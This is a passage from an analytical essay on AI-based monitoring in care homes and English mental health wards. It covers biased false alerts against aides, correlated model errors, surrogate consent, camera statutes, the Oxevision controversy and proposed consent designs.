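The calculation also assumes that false alerts are spread randomly among workers, and the crouching alerts in South Australia show why they might not be. An aide who always kneels beside a resident's chair can trigger the same false alert on every shift. Another might trigger more of them because she looks after the heaviest residents, or a woman who cries out whenever anyone touches her. If the software wrongly flags 2% of such an aide's contacts instead of 1%, she will collect 200 false alerts in 50 weeks. She will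 then look worse than the colleague who is actually abusing people, and collecting more data would only make that false conclusion look more certain.

Software can miss abuse just as systematically. A detection rate of 90% might mean that it recognises nearly every slap and no whispered threats. An aide who only makes threats would then never trigger a true alert, however many months of recordings the software analysed.

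Agreement between several models can make a verdict more reliable, but it helps less when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues combined the verdicts of three models, each of which was wrong on between 21% and 23% of clips. If their errors had been independent, all three would have agreed on about half of the clips and been wrong on only 2% of those. Instead, they agreed on 65% of the clips and were wrong on 9% of those.

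A care home can look for a common cause of repeated alerts by comparing aides who do the same tasks for the same residents. If the alerts continue when another aide takes over a resident's care, the cause is more likely to be the resident's condition, the layout of the room or the software. If the alerts recur when the same aide cares for other residents, she may be hurting them or may just have an unusual way of lifting, so a reviewer should watch clips of her work. These should be mixed with clips of other aides, and the reviewer should not see the alert counts.

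## What consent has to cover when software interprets behaviour

To compare aides by their alerts, a home has to let software analyse thousands of care contacts, each involving a resident. A son who signs a camera consent form for his mother probably imagines footage that someone will check if she gets hurt. With automated monitoring, he may also be agreeing to a daily record of how she sleeps, how often she uses the toilet and whether her dementia is getting worse.

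### What software can work out about a resident

*My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises an essay by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. Blum uses Sensi, an AI device that listens throughout his father's home and records coughs, toilet flushes and snatches of conversation. He asks for his father's consent but questions whether a man of 86 can understand what he is agreeing to. A surrogate in his fifties may not understand much better, since few people know what a company can learn from a year of these recordings.

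A bedroom camera or bed sensor could support many conclusions of this kind. Getting up six times between midnight and dawn suggests a continence problem. Walking to the window more slowly each month suggests physical decline, and long silences suggest low mood. Two people in one bed suggest a sexual relationship. Any of these conclusions could be wrong. For example, a woman who gets up six times may be looking for a husband who died years ago.

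Correct conclusions can also hurt a resident. A daughter who learns from an evening summary that her widowed mother shares her bed with another resident may ask the home to keep them apart. Nobody in England can consent to sexual relations on behalf of an adult who lacks capacity, yet a surrogate who signs a monitoring form could reveal the resident's sex life to her whole family.

Software can analyse all 24 hours of a resident's day, while Care Protect's reviewers sample only about five minutes of it in her private room. Sampling limits how much strangers watch her and also prevents them from charting her sleep, which nobody could do from five minutes a day. But continuous analysis is more likely to catch a single slap.

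A surrogate should ask what a monitoring system keeps before asking how many minutes it processes. Defenders of automated monitoring can argue that software is less embarrassing than a human reviewer because no person sees the resident getting dressed. This is a good argument for a system that discards everything except its alerts, but a much weaker one for a system that keeps a score for every night, because the resident's son, the manager and the supplier can go on reading those scores for years.

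### Why monitoring staff means monitoring residents

Software that judges how an aide treats a resident has to analyse the resident too, even though a provider might describe it as monitoring only the staff. To detect that an aide pulled a resident too hard, the software has to locate her arms as well as the aide's, follow how she moved and perhaps detect a cry. If it learns what is normal in her room, it also learns her habits. Masking her out of the picture would hide whether she flinched.

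Most of the analysed time may not involve staff. If aides spend three hours a day in a resident's room, software that runs continuously also analyses her for the other 21 hours, when she is alone or with visitors. A provider could run the analysis only while someone else is in the room, which would cut the analysed time by up to seven-eighths. The software would then miss a night when nobody came, but a door sensor can detect that without analysing her. It would also miss a fall while she was alone. If her son wants fall alerts, he should agree to them as a separate use with its own justification.

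### Reuse and software updates

Once a home has a nightly record of each resident, other people will find uses for it. A manager could count night-time calls to decide how many aides to put on the rota. That would help residents if the manager hired a second night aide, but harm them if the manager cut one because of a few quiet weeks. An insurer that covers care costs could cite a run of good nights as evidence that a resident needs less care. If a resident broke her hip and her son sued, the home's lawyers could use the log to show that she kept getting up against advice, and the son's lawyers could use it to show that nobody answered the alerts.

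The software supplier may want to use the footage to train its next model. A surrogate who later withdraws consent can stop further use of the footage but may not be able to undo the training, because deleting a clip doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

Under European data protection law, a care home generally needs a compatible purpose or a new legal basis to reuse personal data, and an additional legal ground if the data concerns health or sex life. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also cover data that reveals such matters indirectly. A log from a plain motion sensor could therefore become health data once software uses it to infer a continence problem.

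Privacy protection is patchier in the United States. The federal health privacy rules, HIPAA, apply to most nursing homes but usually not to the maker of a camera that a resident's daughter buys in a shop. The My Health My Data Act (2023) fills part of that gap in Washington State, and it expressly defines health data to include information that a company infers with algorithms.

Suppliers can also add new conclusions after the surrogate has signed. Seven months into South Australia's trial, the project team added the "sit fall" category. That was a minor change to fall detection, but a supplier could just as easily add a depression score to cameras already on the wall. With a vision-language model, the update could be one new sentence in the instructions. Nothing in the room would look different, so neither the resident nor her son would have a reason to ask.

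### What the camera statutes reach

State legislators wrote the older American camera laws with recording in mind. The table shows how five of those laws' technical and time limits apply to automated analysis. Levy and colleagues recorded the first four in 2018, and legislatures may have amended them since.

| State | Rule | Effect on automated analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The device may not take still photographs | Doesn't stop analysis of video, but might stop an alert that includes a snapshot |
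| Utah | The law doesn't cover devices that connect to the internet or transmit data electronically | Depends on whether the rule bans such devices or only leaves them unregulated |
| Louisiana | The law doesn't cover devices connected to the home's computer network | Little, because a device can use its own mobile connection |
| New Mexico | Internet devices need at least 128-bit encryption and a secure connection | None, because the supplier can decrypt the footage and analyse it |
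| Washington | Nursing homes must reconsider monitoring with the resident at least quarterly | Doesn't limit what software infers, but gives someone a regular occasion to ask |

Utah's rule could have the greatest effect, but its meaning is uncertain. Levy and colleagues read it as preventing residents from choosing an internet-connected device, but acknowledge that it might only place such devices outside the statute's scope. A ban would stop a supplier from analysing footage on its own servers and would probably prevent the device from sending alerts to a daughter's phone. If the rule only limits the statute's scope, connected cameras, which are the most intrusive devices, would not be subject to its safeguards, including the need for a roommate's consent.

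New Mexico's rule shows how quickly technical requirements become outdated. It names Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), an encryption method that internet engineers have since replaced because it was insecure. Even modern encryption would protect the footage only from outsiders. The supplier would still receive it, and the rule doesn't restrict what the supplier may infer from it.

Provisions about access to recordings probably do more. Under Minnesota's rule on viewing recordings, a supplier whose employees watch and label clips for training would need written consent from the resident or her surrogate. It is less clear whether a company has accessed a recording if only its software has processed it. The limits on sharing in Illinois and Minnesota also concern recordings, so they would not cover a chart of a resident's sleep that software derived from one.

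Systems that the provider installs mostly fall outside these laws. An Illinois provider could therefore put a clause about AI monitoring in its admission contract without following the statute's procedure for asking the resident. General privacy law and the federal right to personal privacy in nursing homes would still apply. Washington is an exception, since it allows audio or video monitoring of a nursing-home resident only if she asks for it. But its rule doesn't mention radar or bed sensors, which can reveal just as much about how she sleeps.

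### How consent worked on English mental health wards

The closest precedent for automated bedroom monitoring is Oxevision, a camera system used on mental health wards in England. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports that around 40% of National Health Service (NHS) trusts with such wards currently use it. Trusts are the public bodies that run NHS hospitals in England.

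In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman partly upheld a complaint from a patient in Essex, known as Miss B. According to Williamson, the ombudsman found that the trust had failed to seek her consent, give her adequate information, turn the camera off when she asked, or keep proper records of how staff were using it. The monitoring had made her anxiety and fear worse. The ombudsman told the trust to pay her £925, and the trust apologised.

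The problem went beyond a single clerical lapse. The campaign group's summary, Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), cites a 2025 review that could offer only "limited assurance" about how the Essex trust handled consent. After the ombudsman's decision, the trust considered pausing the system altogether but chose to keep it, switched off by default until a patient gives informed consent. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, from an NHS trust in northern England, likewise requires explicit consent before staff activate the system.

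Patients objected to the monitoring itself as well as to the missing consent forms. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* mentions some who chose to sleep in the bathroom or corridor. Sophie Alderman, who killed herself in an Essex hospital in 2022, feared that people were spying on her. According to Hits Radio, her mother told the Lampard Inquiry that the camera had contributed to her paranoia and that there was no clear record that Alderman had understood or consented to it. *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026) covers research in which both nurses and patients feared that video monitoring would breed mistrust and replace human care.

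The system's maker, LIO Health, defends it as a way of saving lives. It told Williamson that Oxevision had flagged 935 ligature incidents, in which a patient tied something around their neck, and 436 other self-harm events on the Essex trust's wards. Its head of patient safety also told the inquiry that the system had helped to prevent falls on a dementia ward. Some of those alerts probably saved lives, but the totals don't show how many incidents staff would have found anyway, and an alert helps only if somebody responds. A lawyer for bereaved families said that staff had muted alerts and left one patient, Elise Sebastian, alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive.

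The Care Quality Commission's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) summarises a review that the regulator commissioned from the consultancy SQW. The reviewers examined 68 documents and carried out 11 interviews. Most of the evidence on self-harm came from one study, which found 44% fewer self-harm incidents and 48% fewer ligature incidents in bedrooms on wards with the technology. One trust also reported a 26% fall in the use of restraint. However, some patients' accounts suggested that the cameras could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it took. The review found that failing to obtain consent could cause significant distress.

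The reviewers warn that much of this material came from people with a stake in the outcome. The findings also date from March 2024 and predate most of the inquiry's evidence on the system. The review therefore supports the claim that consent matters to patients more strongly than the claim that the cameras work.

### What official guidance now requires

Since February 2025, the main guidance has been NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*. Staff must seek consent from any patient with capacity. If a patient lacks capacity, staff must seek consent from an attorney or deputy with authority to give it or, if there is none, make a best-interests decision. They must reassess capacity if the patient's condition changes, and seek the patient's own consent if capacity returns. Hospitals may not use the technology on everyone on a ward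 by default.

The patient's care plan has to name the technology and state why staff are using it, how they will use her data, when they will next review its use and how she can withdraw consent. Hospitals must define a tool's intended use before they buy it, and repeat their assessments if they want to use it in a new setting. They may reuse her data only for her own care, unless she or her lawful representative gives informed consent or there is another lawful basis. These rules cover several problems that camera statutes miss, but they don't require fresh consent when a software update lets the tool infer something new on the same ward.

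The guidance also has little force of its own. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called it vague because it doesn't oblige trusts to comply, although the laws behind it do. In an update to *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), Rethink Mental Illness asked hospitals to pause the system until they could show they were following the principles. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (2025) is more favourable to the technology, but also opposes blanket use.

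The Care Quality Commission's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* has inspectors look for consent or a best-interests assessment, an individual care plan and clear signs. It also rules out covert use. The Commission's *Vision based monitoring systems* bars hospitals from using the technology to monitor people continually to keep them safe from abuse or neglect. The inspection checklist allows exceptions, such as using a stored clip to corroborate an allegation against staff.

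This guidance covers mental health wards, including those for older adults, so it doesn't bind care homes. But it weakens the case for citing hospital cameras as a model for detecting abuse in care homes, because the regulator forbids hospitals to use the cameras routinely for that purpose.

Further restrictions may follow. The Lampard Inquiry scheduled a hearing in October 2026 on possible interim recommendations about the technology (*October 2026 Hearing*, 2026). Lawyers for campaigners and bereaved families want it removed throughout England, according to Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026). The group also reports that NHS England referred ten trusts to the Care Quality Commission after the campaigners reviewed how trusts were using the system.

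Miss B could ask staff to turn the camera off and later complain that they hadn't, but a resident with advanced dementia can do neither. If hospitals failed to get consent from patients who could speak for themselves, care homes will need stronger checks than a policy that tells staff to ask for consent.

### Whether a surrogate may agree to more than protection

A surrogate holds power for the resident's benefit, so arguably he can consent only to what benefits her. By that reasoning, a son can agree to alerts for rough handling because they might protect his mother, but he can't let a supplier train its next product on footage of her morning wash, because that benefits the company and strangers. Rachel Harger, a solicitor for Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all", since patients can meaningfully consent only to something with a clinical justification. On this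 view, the son's consent can't justify scoring his mother's mood if there is no good reason to do it.

English law already takes a similar approach to research. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a study that would normally need consent can include a person who lacks capacity only if it could benefit her without a disproportionate burden, or if it seeks knowledge about her condition or its care, with negligible risk to her and no significant intrusion on her privacy. Researchers must consult someone who cares about her. They must not do anything she appears to object to, unless it is meant to protect her from harm or relieve discomfort. A supplier training a commercial product may not regard its work as research, and so may never apply these rules.

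A strict limit could also override the resident's own values. A woman who volunteered for dementia studies while she had capacity might well have wanted her recordings to help other people. Substituted judgment would let her surrogate agree to that use, but only with evidence of what she would have wanted, and most residents have left no such evidence.

People who fear the effects of refusal worry first about residents with no visitors, who would go unmonitored if monitoring required consent and nobody was available to give it. The same concern applies to training the software. Developers need recordings of people with severe dementia, whom the Japanese fall study excluded. If surrogates can never agree to training, the software may keep working worst for the residents who most need protection.

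The argument about the resident with no visitors depends on the software protecting her, and no published field test has shown that it protects residents from abuse by staff. It also depends on refusal being all or nothing, but a surrogate could accept alerts for rough handling and refuse sleep scores if the supplier made that possible. The argument about training is harder to answer. Research with ethical review could supply the recordings, because reviewers can insist on secure storage and limit who watches the clips. That is slower and more expensive than relying on a sentence in the supplier's terms of service, but it would at least require someone to consider the people in the footage.

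Relatives' choices may also differ from those residents would make. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2014 survey about visible cameras by HC-One, a British care-home company. In the survey, 87% of relatives supported the cameras, compared with 63% of staff and 47% of residents. If those percentages held among matched pairs of residents and relatives, at least 40 in every 100 pairs would include a relative who supported cameras and a resident who didn't. The survey is old and asked about cameras rather than software, but the paper also cites research in which people with dementia disliked remote monitoring while their carers put safety first.

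### Designs for better consent

A consent form could list each use of the software separately, with an unticked box for each. A son deciding for his mother might accept alerts for rough handling and refuse mood scores, staffing analysis and model training. This would stop a provider from treating a worried relative's wish for protection as permission for everything else. He might still tick every box because he is tired, or because the home won't accept his mother otherwise, so the law would have to stop homes from making optional uses a condition of admission. The form should also state whether refusing a use stops the software from calculating the result or only hides it from the family, because a supplier can still sell a hidden mood score or lose it in a data breach.

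Consent could expire after three or six months, or sooner if a software update adds a new inference. Washington's quarterly reviews are a precedent. A home with 41 monitored bedrooms would have to carry out 164 reviews a year, or about three a week, which is manageable, but staff may be tempted to copy and paste from earlier reviews. At each review, they should therefore check what the monitoring has found since the last one. If two weeks of recording have explained the bruises, the reason for monitoring has gone. Automatic expiry could also leave a resident unprotected because her son forgot to reply, so the home should have to contact him before it switches anything off.

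Blurring protects a resident's privacy from people who watch the footage, but the software may still analyse the clear image first. Even when residents are shown as stick figures, a viewer can still see that two people are in bed. Blurring may also hide a facial expression or bruise that would prove abuse. Mulvenna and colleagues also suggest that masking or blurring may make footage less truthful. A system could instead store encrypted clear footage and let a reviewer unlock the relevant minutes after an alert.

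Processing footage on a device in the room does more to prevent its reuse, because the supplier never receives the recording. But the device still has to send its conclusions to someone, and a report such as "restless, up six times" reveals a good deal about a resident even without a picture. The supplier can also change what the device infers by updating its software, unless the home has to approve each update.

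An independent advocate could help a resident who has no relatives, or whose relative has his own reasons for wanting to watch her. The advocate could ask questions that a frightened son might not think of, such as who receives the sleep reports. To be effective, the advocate would need enough time, a right to see the system's settings and a way to challenge the decision. An advocate with 60 residents to visit may do little more than countersign the form.

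Finally, a home could treat distress as an objection. If a resident turned away from the camera, covered it or started sleeping in a corridor chair, staff would pause the monitoring, and someone independent would decide within a few days whether it could resume. They could leave the camera off for a week to see whether the resident settled. The research rules suggest a narrow exception for protecting the resident from harm, and fresh, unexplained bruises might justify using it. This approach depends on staff recording distress honestly, and an abusive aide would have a reason to report that the camera upsets a resident.

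A resident's behaviour can show that she objects to a device only if she notices it, so this safeguard weakens as the technology becomes less obtrusive. She can turn away from a camera on a shelf, but she can't react to a radar sensor behind a wall panel, so her calm is no evidence that she accepts it. Nor can she show distress at a sleep score she doesn't know exists. Only limits on what the software calculates and who receives the results can protect her from monitoring she doesn't notice.
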